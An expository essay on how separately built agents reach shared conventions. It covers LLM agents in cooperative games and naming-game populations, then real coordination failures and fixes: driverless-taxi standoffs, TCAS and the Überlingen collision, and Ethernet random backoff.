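A language model is a program trained on a very large sample of mostly human writing to continue text. An agent built on one can read a description of a game and choose an action without practising first. The words in the description can serve as shared labels, so two agents that both read "left" and "right" are in the same position as the people who both said "heads". Models that learned from similar text may also share habits, such as favouring the letter A. Either could let separately built agents settle on the same option, but a description contains many possible cues, and the agents still have to use the same one.

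### Nine small games

Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent on nine small cooperative games. A text agent reads the rules and the history of play, then names its next action. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program that can play either role. In the prompts, the researchers told the agents that they would meet independently made partners, and asked for policies that would do well in cross-play.

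Writing one program corresponds to one training run, so a code agent can have two kinds of cross-play score. One is for pairs of programs that the same model wrote on separate occasions, and the other is for pairs written by different models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote six programs per game. The last column shows what a pair can earn with no shared code.

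| Game | Self-play | Same model, separate programs | Different models | Safe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 | 50 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 8 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 | – |

Ad-Hoc Conventions is a ten-round version of Cat and Dog that replaces the animals with coloured levers and the light with shapes. In Narrow Tunnel, two agents must swap ends through a passage with room for only one, and they lose a point for every turn they take. In the first two games, programs by different models scored much lower than they would have by playing safe. The scores for programs by the same model are rough, because they come from only three pairs of programs per model.

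Text agents cost more to run, so Hayler and colleagues mostly paired each one with another instance of the same model. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast still failed often in seven of the nine games. In the game closest to the lever game, the agents choose among five equally good levers for ten rounds, and each agent sees the levers under its own private numbering. A pair would average 9.2 matches if, after any first-round mismatch, one agent kept its lever and the other switched to it. Grok pairs averaged 6.1 matches and GPT pairs averaged 7.2.

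### Opposite conventions that both seem natural

Hayler and colleagues kept the original Cat and Dog payoffs, so removing the wall between the players led to a safe 5, while a signal could gain or lose them 10. Suppose Bob reads Alice's light the way she means it with probability r. Signalling then earns

10r − 10(1 − r) = 20r − 10

on average, which beats the safe 5 only if r is above 3/4. An agent that has never met its partner would need a good reason to be that confident.

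Hayler and colleagues published the reasoning text from one failed game. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code. It then matched "action" with the first option, so that a lit bulb meant cat, and chose to signal because 10 was better than 5. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, described "light on = dog" as "the natural convention" and guessed dog without considering bailing out.

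Gemini 3 Pro used its code consistently, so it coordinated well with itself. Other models had no code. Given the same situation 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking each turned the light on regardless of which pet it saw. A light that is always on gives Bob no information, so he should bail out. Pairs of Grok text agents averaged −0.75, about the same as guessing.

A model that has its own idea of what is natural should do well when it knows that its partner is a copy of itself. Hayler and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling the agent this, which made the models rely more on a shared convention but did not give them one. GPT-5.2 had taken the safe option of removing the wall in about 75% of cases, and this fell to about 5%. The change would have been sensible if GPT-5.2 had then used one code reliably, but as Alice it turned the light on for both pets.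 Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had nearly always removed the wall, but now did so only about half the time when they saw a dog.

### Changing only the words

The agents' choices changed with the wording of the game, though an agent that reasoned only from the payoffs would have acted the same way in every version. Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red light and a blue light, and in a separate test translated the whole description into German. With coloured lights, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think did so less often. In German, Qwen3-14B ended the game early even more often.

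The code agents most often chose a code by putting both lists in order and matching them up. This is Boutilier's remedy of a shared ranking, and it works if everyone ranks the same way. The agents agreed that cat comes before dog, but some put "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so a dark bulb meant cat.

In English, strict alphabetical order also puts "off" first, but other languages can give a different order. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). If the translation uses *an* and *aus* for on and off, "on" comes first too, and a German agent ends up with the same code as an English one. If it uses *ein* and *aus*, "off" still comes first, and the two agents end up with opposite codes. A designer who tells agents to use alphabetical order therefore also has to specify the exact words.

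### Where wording helps

Ordering worked very well in Tiny Hanabi Fixed. Each of two players holds card 1 or card 2. The first player picks A, B or C, and the second player sees that choice before replying. B leads to a safe score of 8. The first player can instead use A and C to signal which card it holds, and either of two opposite codes can earn 10. Nearly all the code agents matched A with 1 and C with 2, and programs written by different models averaged 9.53. A method that ignores labels, as other-play does, would score only 8.

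The same habit lowered scores in the original Tiny Hanabi, where the only code that always earns 10 matches A with 2 and C with 1. The payoffs alone identify this code, but some programs followed alphabetical order while others used the payoffs. As a result, the average score fell from 9.48 in self-play to 6.48 when different models played together.

Hayler and colleagues built another game around this conflict. One lever had a slightly higher reward of 1.01, and a big red arrow pointed to another. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher reward. Both cues are easy to see, and either would work if every agent followed it. The people who had to choose between a lone Chinese city and two famous presidents faced a similar clash of cues.

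Text agents did best when the meaning of the options pointed to one answer. In Hint-Guess, one player knows which of the partner's cards is the target and must show a card from its own hand as a clue. If it holds an identical card, the choice is obvious. Otherwise it may have to show a similar card, or an unfamiliar one that the partner can match by elimination. In small tests of each case, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast won every game except when the clue required both similarity and elimination, where they won 92%. Code agents did poorly because they resorted to sorting the cards or counting positions.

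### Stronger models and longer reasoning

More capable models were not reliably better at recognising that they had no shared code. The small Qwen3-14B removed the wall in Cat and Dog more than 95% of the time when it saw a dog, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with around a trillion parameters, always used the light. Hayler and colleagues also tested three newer models at different reasoning settings. The table shows how often each one, as Alice, removed the wall.

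| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Reasoning clearly helped Claude Opus 5. But GPT-5.6 Sol played safe far less often than the older GPT-5.2, even at high reasoning effort. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. According to Hayler and colleagues, longer reasoning gave the smaller models more chances to invent a convention and assume the partner shared it. They report the same pattern for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 are too uncertain to show a trend.

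### Shared written principles

Designers who want their agents to work with strangers may agree on a general training method. Hayler and colleagues propose an equivalent for language models called a coordination-friendly definition, a short text of general principles that all the designers put in their agents' prompts. Under their version, an agent should avoid any signalling code that an equivalent code could replace, and any division of roles that the players could swap.

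The principles lowered the failure rate of text agents in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The average scores are less favourable. Each table cell shows the result without the principles, then with them.

| Game | Grok failures | Grok score | GPT failures | GPT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% → 0% | −0.75 → 5.00 | 9% → 0% | 4.50 → 5.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 4% → 0% | 95.8 → 50.0 | 16% → 0% | 82.7 → 50.0 |
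| Tiny Hanabi | 23% → 5% | 7.38 → 8.22 | 10% → 18% | 8.92 → 7.64 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 21% → 3% | 7.80 → 7.78 | 20% → 13% | 7.88 → 7.20 |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% → 30% | −149.7 → −15.9 | 10% → 10% | −13.0 → −13.7 |

In Ad-Hoc Conventions, the agents could have used a round or two to establish a code and then earned 10 a round. With the principles, they took the safe 5 every time and gave up between 40% and 48% of their score. Their failure rate still improved, because only games that earn 49.5 or less count as failures. In Brittle Bridge, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses, with a penalty of 1,000 points, if both stay on it for more than one turn. Grok agents with the principles got stuck waiting for each other more often, but their average score rose because waiting loses far fewer points than a collapse.

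The principles did not clearly help in the five-lever game, where Grok's score rose from 6.1 to 6.3 and GPT's fell from 7.2 to 6.9. Agents following the principles are supposed to avoid arbitrary choices, but when the levers are identical they have to choose arbitrarily.

A shared text can be very effective when a safe option exists. Hayler and colleagues paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination to play five games each of Cat and Dog. With the principles in the prompt, every pair scored 5 in every game. Worked examples of good coordination in three other games were much less reliable, and two of the 16 pairings still averaged −1.

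The researchers also had a program search for better principles by rewriting them and keeping the versions that raised cross-play scores. The resulting text was about two thirds shorter. It tells agents to prefer actions that would still be reasonable if the partner interpreted the situation differently. The search used only code agents and two games, but the new text also helped Grok 4.1 Fast, running as a text agent, more than the handwritten text did.

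### Picking the same answer once

The simplest way to compare language models with people is to use a focal-point question, which two players answer once and separately. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) used the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, including the lists of cities. Its main analysis covers seven openly available models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2 and GPT-oss families. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

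When asked only to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more than people did. Their advantage shrank when the task was to match a partner, because people change their answers when they want to match. In the matching task, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, people used several kinds of cue, including cultural ones, while the models tended to choose whatever was central in the list or structure of the options.

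More reasoning did not help here either. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification that ended with a rule such as "take the first option", which fails when each agent sees the options in its own random order. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans worked much better and raised their performance to or above the human level in both cities. Asking for the option most salient to humans had little effect, although that sounds like a more direct description of a focal point.

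Models from the same family matched more often than models from different families, as expected if similar training produces similar tendencies. Aharon and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but on a smaller scale.

### Populations that settle on a name

The tests described so far involve two agents. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had whole groups of language-model agents play the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025. Each group consisted of copies of one model: Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the standard version, 24 agents met in random pairs and each named one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained a record of its last five meetings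 but no information that it belonged to a group. The letters appeared in a new random order for every agent at every meeting, so "take the first letter" could not serve as a convention.

Groups reached a shared name with all four models. This took about 15 rounds of play across the group for three of the models and longer for Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

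The groups did not settle on all names equally often. With the full alphabet, they always settled on A, because individual agents already preferred it. But groups also favoured certain names even when individual agents showed no initial preference. With the two names Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with an even split, yet groups of these agents settled on M much more readily than on Q.

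The researchers traced the bias to how agents respond to mixed experience. After one success, an agent kept its name 99.4% of the time, and after one failure it switched to its partner's name 97.3% of the time. If every agent followed these two habits exactly, no group would ever reach agreement, because two agents that played Q and M would swap names and the number playing each name would never change. This is the same cycle of best replies as in the lever game, but across a population.

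Longer memories break the cycle. After an agent has failed twice, switching names in between, it switches again 84.8% of the time if it has just played Q and met M, but only 45.1% of the time if it has just played M and met Q. Failures therefore move more agents from Q to M than from M to Q, and once M has a lead, agents meet it more often.

Flint Ashery and colleagues describe this as collective bias without individual bias. But the individual agents are unbiased only in their first move. Swapping Q and M in an agent's memory does not simply swap its choice probabilities, so its full policy treats the two names differently. Detecting this bias would require testing agents on many possible histories, not just their first choices, and the number of histories grows quickly with the number of names.

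The bias also affected how easily a minority could change the convention. The researchers started groups in full agreement and added committed agents, which always used the other name. For Llama 3, as few as one agent in a group of 48 (2%) could overturn the weaker name, while one Llama 2 group needed 16 out of 24 (67%). Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. In the human experiments, the threshold was near 25%, but language models have no single threshold because it depends on both the model and the name.

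### Could the models be repeating what they have read?

Published studies of the naming game report that groups reach agreement, and the models may have been trained on those studies. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the groups could be reproducing known results. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the models recognised the setup. Most identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice after a success. Many also predicted that play would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that using unusual symbols would not solve this problem, because the game's structure would still be recognisable.

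Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models had described a different game, since every model they tested, when asked, described it as a game between two players rather than within a population. Two players who repeat their first success will keep agreeing, but in a population the same rule would preserve whatever names different pairs happened to match on first. The researchers also argue that a model following a memorised script would keep an established name, whereas their agents abandoned one when a committed minority opposed it.

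I agree with the reply that knowing groups converge does not tell an agent which letter to choose, so a memorised result cannot by itself solve the strategy agreement problem. But even without knowing about the experiment, models could share a preference for certain labels, and copies of one model will share any such preference exactly.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested for this with twelve openly available models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Groups of 24 agents chose among ten names. Ten of the models formed conventions, six of them by the fiftieth meeting, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. Five of those six had detailed records, which show that the agents matched in all of the first 20 meetings, always on the first name in the list. These agents did not need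 to negotiate because they already favoured the same name before they met.

Every agent had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, the five models needed 75 to 129 meetings to agree, but they still settled on the same name as before. The agents therefore shared a preference for the name itself as well as for its position. The simple naming game, which has no such preferences, takes a median of 2,076 meetings. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached agreement in only two of three shuffled runs, and took 14 to 24 times as long as with the fixed list.

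Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised the experiments, and their answers did not predict their behaviour. This weakens the argument from recognition, at least for small models. Irrelevant details of the prompt mattered more. Phi-3 formed conventions in 90% of runs when the prompt described the agent's character in a sentence, but in none when the prompt gave the same description in a table. Llama-3.1-8B never formed one in the standard setting but always did when the prompt described it as self-interested.

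The committed minority needed to change a convention was not the same size for language models as for humans. Of the seven models for which Bin Tareaf could estimate a threshold, two changed convention with a minority of 20% and five needed at least 30%. Two other models did not change convention even with a minority of 40%.

### Luck in small groups, bias in large ones

A group can agree on a name even if its agents have no preference between names and get no reward for matching. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) explains how with a simple model. Each agent holds a probability for each name. A speaker draws a name at random from its probabilities, and the listener moves a fraction α of the way towards certainty in that name. If two agents each give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 50%, and α is 0.1, hearing "cat" once raises the listener's probability for "cat"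 to 55%. This makes the listener slightly more likely to say "cat" to someone else.

The process starts because agents exchange words rather than probabilities. If a speaker could transmit its 50:50 split, the listener would stay at 50:50 and the group would never leave the symmetric state. But the speaker has to choose one word, and the group treats that random choice as evidence.

To measure agreement, Tanaka averages the agents' probabilities and adds up their squares, which gives the chance that two words drawn from the average would match. With N agents and K names, one conversation in an evenly split group raises this chance by

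(α²/N²) × (1 − 1/K)

on average. A round of N conversations therefore raises it by an amount proportional to 1/N, so luck works 100 times more slowly in a group of 800 than in a group of 8. A small bias in every agent does not weaken in this way, because each agent applies it about once a round whatever the group's size. Small groups should thus agree on a name by luck, and large groups should follow the bias.

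Experiments with GPT-4o fit this prediction. When 8 agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run, but with 800 agents "Cat" won consistently. Repeated tests with a small group could therefore suggest that either convention might win, even if a large deployment of the same model would nearly always settle on the same one.

### Groups that mix models

Groups of identical copies are the easiest case, since the agents share every habit. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed models of different strength, and used newer ones than the earlier population studies. They tested seven families, including GPT-5 and a Claude group made up of Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. (By contrast, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses stored choice probabilities from four models, which makes long simulations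 affordable but provides no evidence about other models.)

A standard group had 24 agents, eight from each of three models in a family. The researchers gave each model its own meaningless five-letter label and filled its agents' memories with that label, so the group began in complete disagreement. The prompt mentioned neither a reward nor a goal of agreement. In every family, the strongest model's label won most often over 108 trials. When only two models took part, the larger one's label won between 67% and 83% of the time, depending on the family. When three models of similar size came from different families, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, which does not clearly show that any model had an advantage.

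Minegishi and colleagues think that stronger models win because they exaggerate the majority in their memory. If 12 of an agent's 20 remembered labels are the same, a simple imitator says that label 60% of the time, while a stronger model says it more often. The stronger model's agents therefore keep repeating their original label after the weaker model's agents have begun to mix labels. They behave a little like a committed minority, although they too switch when enough of their memory changes. The researchers estimated the strength of this tendency for three model families and found that it rose with model size. However, they made these estimates from the same trials whose winners they wanted to explain, so the match between the estimates and the winners is weaker evidence than a successful prediction about new groups would be.

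## Cases from systems in use

Three companies now run driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, so cars with separately built software regularly meet there. Videos from Austin and San Francisco show such cars blocking one another. Engineers faced similar problems in aircraft and computer networks decades earlier and documented the failures and remedies far better.

### Taking opposite roles

Drivers in the same country must all keep to the same side of the road. When two cars meet where there is room for only one, the drivers must do different things, because one has to go while the other waits. They still face a strategy agreement problem, because either the eastbound or the westbound driver could go first. Either order works if both drivers follow it. If both try to go first, they block each other, and if both wait, neither moves.

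In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated two cars that had to swap ends of a narrow corridor with a side pocket. The cars succeeded in all 100 runs when committed to the same assignment and in none when committed to opposite assignments. When both followed the rule "whichever is closer to the narrow part goes first", they succeeded in 76% of runs. The failures came when the cars were almost equally close, because noise and delay could then lead them to different answers.

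Their own method did better. Each car keeps a running preference for one of the two assignments, watches how the other car moves, and shifts towards the role that fits. A small lead for one assignment grows, as it does when two agents learn the lever game together. The method succeeded in all 100 runs with every type of partner, including a copy of itself. However, the researchers gave each car its own random starting bias, and the method handles only two cars and two options at a time.

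Qi and colleagues attribute some real standoffs between cars from the same company to identical software, which they argue leaves the cars unable to take different roles. Identical software alone doesn't explain a standoff. Two cars on a real street have different surroundings, so the same program can make one go and the other wait.

### Driverless cars that blocked one another

The evidence for the best-known case in the research literature is thin. Hayler and colleagues write that Waymo's cars have had tie-breaking problems like the one in their Narrow Tunnel game. Their only source is a video that one of them, Jakob Foerster, posted on X in July 2024, describing it as two Waymo cars failing to coordinate. A video can show that two cars stopped, but not what either car's software predicted the other would do.

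A better documented standoff took place in San Francisco on 6 December 2025, when three Waymo cars blocked a dead-end street. Waymo told reporters that two of the cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn, according to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that the third car came from the other direction and appeared to stop when it sensed them. A follow-up video, described in Futurism's *Bumper to Bumper*, shows an apparent Waymo employee climbing into one car and backing it up by hand. The other car then started to drive away but soon stopped again.

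Two cars turning in a tight space have to move in some order, so failed agreement is one possible explanation for the incident. One car could also have misjudged a distance after both had settled on an order. The third car had good reason to stop because the street was blocked. All three belonged to one company, and if they ran the same software, the incident was closer to a poor self-play result than to a clash between separately trained conventions. Waymo said it was looking into the incident further.

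An earlier video looks more like a failure to agree on roles. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes a clip from November 2024 in which two Waymo cars are stuck behind a delivery van. A third has stopped while apparently trying to pass the van from the other direction, with a fourth behind it. One pair had to make room for the other, and either could have done so if the street behind it was clear. Again, only the cars' internal records could show whether each pair was waiting for the other to move.

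In October 2026, a Waymo and a Zoox, a taxi from an Amazon company, met head-on on a narrow Austin street with parked cars on both sides, and a Tesla Cybercab got stuck with them. The fullest account is *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese article posted to the user platform of the news site 凤凰网. According to the person who filmed the encounter, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly tried to back out of its way. Herger's *First Robotaxi Triell* (2026) describes what appears to be the same encounter and calls it the first three-way standoff on film.

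This case most closely matches the problem of separately designed agents meeting as strangers. According to the article, the cause was that the companies have no shared way to negotiate. The details only partly fit that explanation, because a Waymo that advances and a Cybercab that backs up have chosen compatible roles. The obstacle may have been the Zoox or a lack of space. Neither account includes a statement from any of the companies.

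Another Austin standoff began with a driving error. A Cybercab passenger reported that a Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane and come to a stop facing the Cybercab while a second Waymo came up behind. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes the Cybercab as having no room to move in either direction. The rule about lanes was already settled, and one car broke it. The cars also did not have two equally good ways out, because the Cybercab could not back up unless the car behind it moved first.

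Some blockages have causes unrelated to agreement. Fox News' *Swarm of empty, driverless Waymos overrun Atlanta neighborhood* describes empty cars circling cul-de-sacs, apparently because of a routing problem. The Miami Herald reported that during a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and sent the company more than 7,000 requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed, which overwhelmed the system. The cars were waiting for Waymo to answer, not for another car to choose a role.

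### How two aircraft choose opposite manoeuvres

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers on the ground. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and first warns the crew that another aircraft is close. If a collision still looks possible, typically 15 to 35 seconds ahead, it instructs the crew to climb or descend.

Two aircraft on a collision course must not both climb or both descend. TCAS makes their choices fit together in three steps:

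1. The first aircraft to identify the other as a threat picks the direction that should leave more vertical space between them.
2. It sends the other aircraft a restriction. If it has chosen to climb, the message is "do not pass above me", so the other aircraft must descend.
3. If both choose the same direction at nearly the same moment, the aircraft with the higher address reverses its choice and the other keeps its own.

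The address is a 24-bit number that identifies the aircraft's radio transponder. No two aircraft should have the same address, so one is always higher. The rule ranks the agents, as Boutilier's shared ordering does. It is more reliable than "the closer car goes first" because both aircraft use the same two numbers, whereas two cars' estimates of a distance differ slightly.

### The Überlingen collision

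On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation published its report in May 2004. Both aircraft had working TCAS, and the two systems had chosen compatible manoeuvres.

The aircraft were flying at the same height, about 36,000 feet. The controller responsible for them worked for Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, and was covering two workstations alone. He noticed the danger late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing crew followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, one crew member pointed out the instruction to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down.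 The controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions, then repeated his instruction to descend. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided.

The table shows how each combination of rules would have moved the aircraft. The controller had given the Boeing no new instruction, so following him meant staying level.

| | Boeing follows TCAS | Boeing follows the controller |
|---|---|---|
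| **Tupolev follows TCAS** | Tupolev climbs, Boeing descends | Tupolev climbs, Boeing stays level |
| **Tupolev follows the controller** | Both descend | Tupolev descends, Boeing stays level |

The combination that occurred is the only one of the four that sends both aircraft in the same direction. Each crew had a defensible reason for its choice. TCAS is designed on the assumption that crews will follow it, while the Tupolev's operating manual described controllers' instructions as the main protection and TCAS as an additional aid. The BFU listed the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre against TCAS and the controller's late reaction among the immediate causes. It listed incomplete and partly contradictory international and national rules on TCAS among the underlying causes.

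The record therefore strongly supports a diagnosis of failed agreement over which instruction took priority. It was not a pure case of strategy agreement, since the two priorities were not equally good. A controller may not know what TCAS has told the crews, and this one had no way to find out in time. There had been an earlier warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided. One crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend instead of TCAS's instruction to climb, while the other jet was descending on TCAS's instruction. About 100 people were injured as the jets avoided each other at the last second.

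The BFU recommended a single priority rule in October 2002, during its investigation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets flight standards, changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction, even if it conflicts with a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the TCAS instruction.

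Engineers also prepared for crews that do not comply. TCAS version 7.1 is better than earlier versions at detecting when two aircraft are climbing or descending together at nearly the same height, and it can then reverse its instructions. If one crew keeps descending despite being told to climb, the system can tell the other crew to climb. The European Union required this version on existing airliners by December 2015.

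### Random delay in shared networks

Early Ethernet, developed in the 1970s, let many computers send data over one cable. A computer listened first and sent only if the cable was quiet. If two computers started at almost the same moment, their signals collided and neither message got through. Both computers then had to resend at different times, but nothing about the messages determined which should go first.

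After a collision, each Ethernet station waits for a random time before trying again, which makes another collision less likely. After its nth collision in a row, a station picks a whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, with every number equally likely, and waits for that many time slots. The range stops growing after ten collisions, and a station gives up after 16 failed attempts. In the original ten-megabit standard, a slot lasts 51.2 microseconds, long enough for a station to notice that another has already begun sending.

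Suppose two stations have just collided for the first time. Each picks 0 or 1, so they pick the same number and collide again with probability 1/2. After a second collision they pick from four numbers, and the probability is 1/4. The probability that they are still colliding after k retries is

(1/2) × (1/4) × … × (1/2ᵏ) = 2^(−k(k+1)/2).

When two Ethernet stations collide, each waits a random number of time slots before retrying, and the range they pick from doubles after each collision. The chance that they are still colliding is 1/8 after two retries, 1/64 after three and 1/1,024 after four. On average they need about 1.64 retries, compared with 2 if they always picked from two numbers. The stations need no names and no agreed order, but their random choices must be independent.

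Chance can also give one station an advantage. Suppose station A wins and immediately has another message to send, which collides with station B's waiting one. This is the first collision for A's new message, so A picks 0 or 1, while B's message has now collided twice, so B picks a whole number from 0 to 3. A goes first with probability 5/8, B goes first with probability 1/8, and they collide again with probability 1/4. A busy station can keep winning this way, although the rules treat both stations alike.

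Modern wired networks mostly avoid collisions by giving each device its own link. Wi-Fi devices share the air and still use random delays.

### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Example | What the agents need | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | Priority on a hill | The same rule and a difference they both judge alike | Near ties, or a partner with another rule |
| Unique identifiers | TCAS addresses | Distinct numbers, a way to exchange them and a rule for using them | A broken link, or a crew that does not comply |
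| Random delay | Ethernet | Independent random choices and time to try again | When a single miss is too costly |

Agents can follow a common rule without communicating if it depends on a difference they can easily see. When two vehicles meet on a hill where the road is too narrow for both, California law requires the one going downhill to give way and, if necessary, back up. This settles most meetings on steep streets but doesn't help on flat ones. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco told KTVU that engineers can update every car in a fleet immediately. A company can therefore impose such a rule quickly on its own cars, but not on a rival's.

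Identifiers could settle the cases that a rule about hills doesn't cover, but cars from different companies would need a common message format and a rule about which car goes first based on its number. Aviation has an international body that can set both.

Random delay suits stopped cars better than aircraft. If two cars each wait a random time of up to five seconds before moving, and each can see the other start within half a second, they start too close together about 19% of the time and have to stop and try again. After three attempts, fewer than 1% of pairs are still stuck. The crews at Überlingen had 36 seconds from the first TCAS instruction to the collision, and a wrong guess could be fatal. Even random delay depends on a common rule, because a car that never waits will always go first, and two such cars will block each other.

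### Missing counts and causes

These cases cannot show how often failures of agreement happen, because people post videos of cars that get stuck and not of the far more common meetings that go smoothly. Official collision records do not fill the gap. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies testing driverless cars to report collisions that cause damage, injury or death, so a standoff without a collision need not be reported. The department's list of 915 reports as of 9 January 2026 includes no Waymo report for 6 December 2025, although Waymo acknowledged contact between two cars that day. Alvarez cites safety data covering 271 million miles of Waymo driving, but calculating a rate of standoffs would also require a count of them over the same distance.

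The cases also cannot show that learning caused the failures. TCAS and Ethernet follow rules that engineers wrote by hand, so agents can need symmetry breaking without having learned anything. The reports on driverless cars do not establish whether a learned policy, a fixed safety rule or a faulty measurement made each car stop. Investigators could look for the cause by using the cars' logs to replay a standoff in simulation, first with the original pair and then with one car's software controlling both cars. If the cars got stuck only in the first replay, incompatible conventions would be a likely cause. Investigators would then have to change the learned parts of the software one at a time to find out whether training had produced those conventions.
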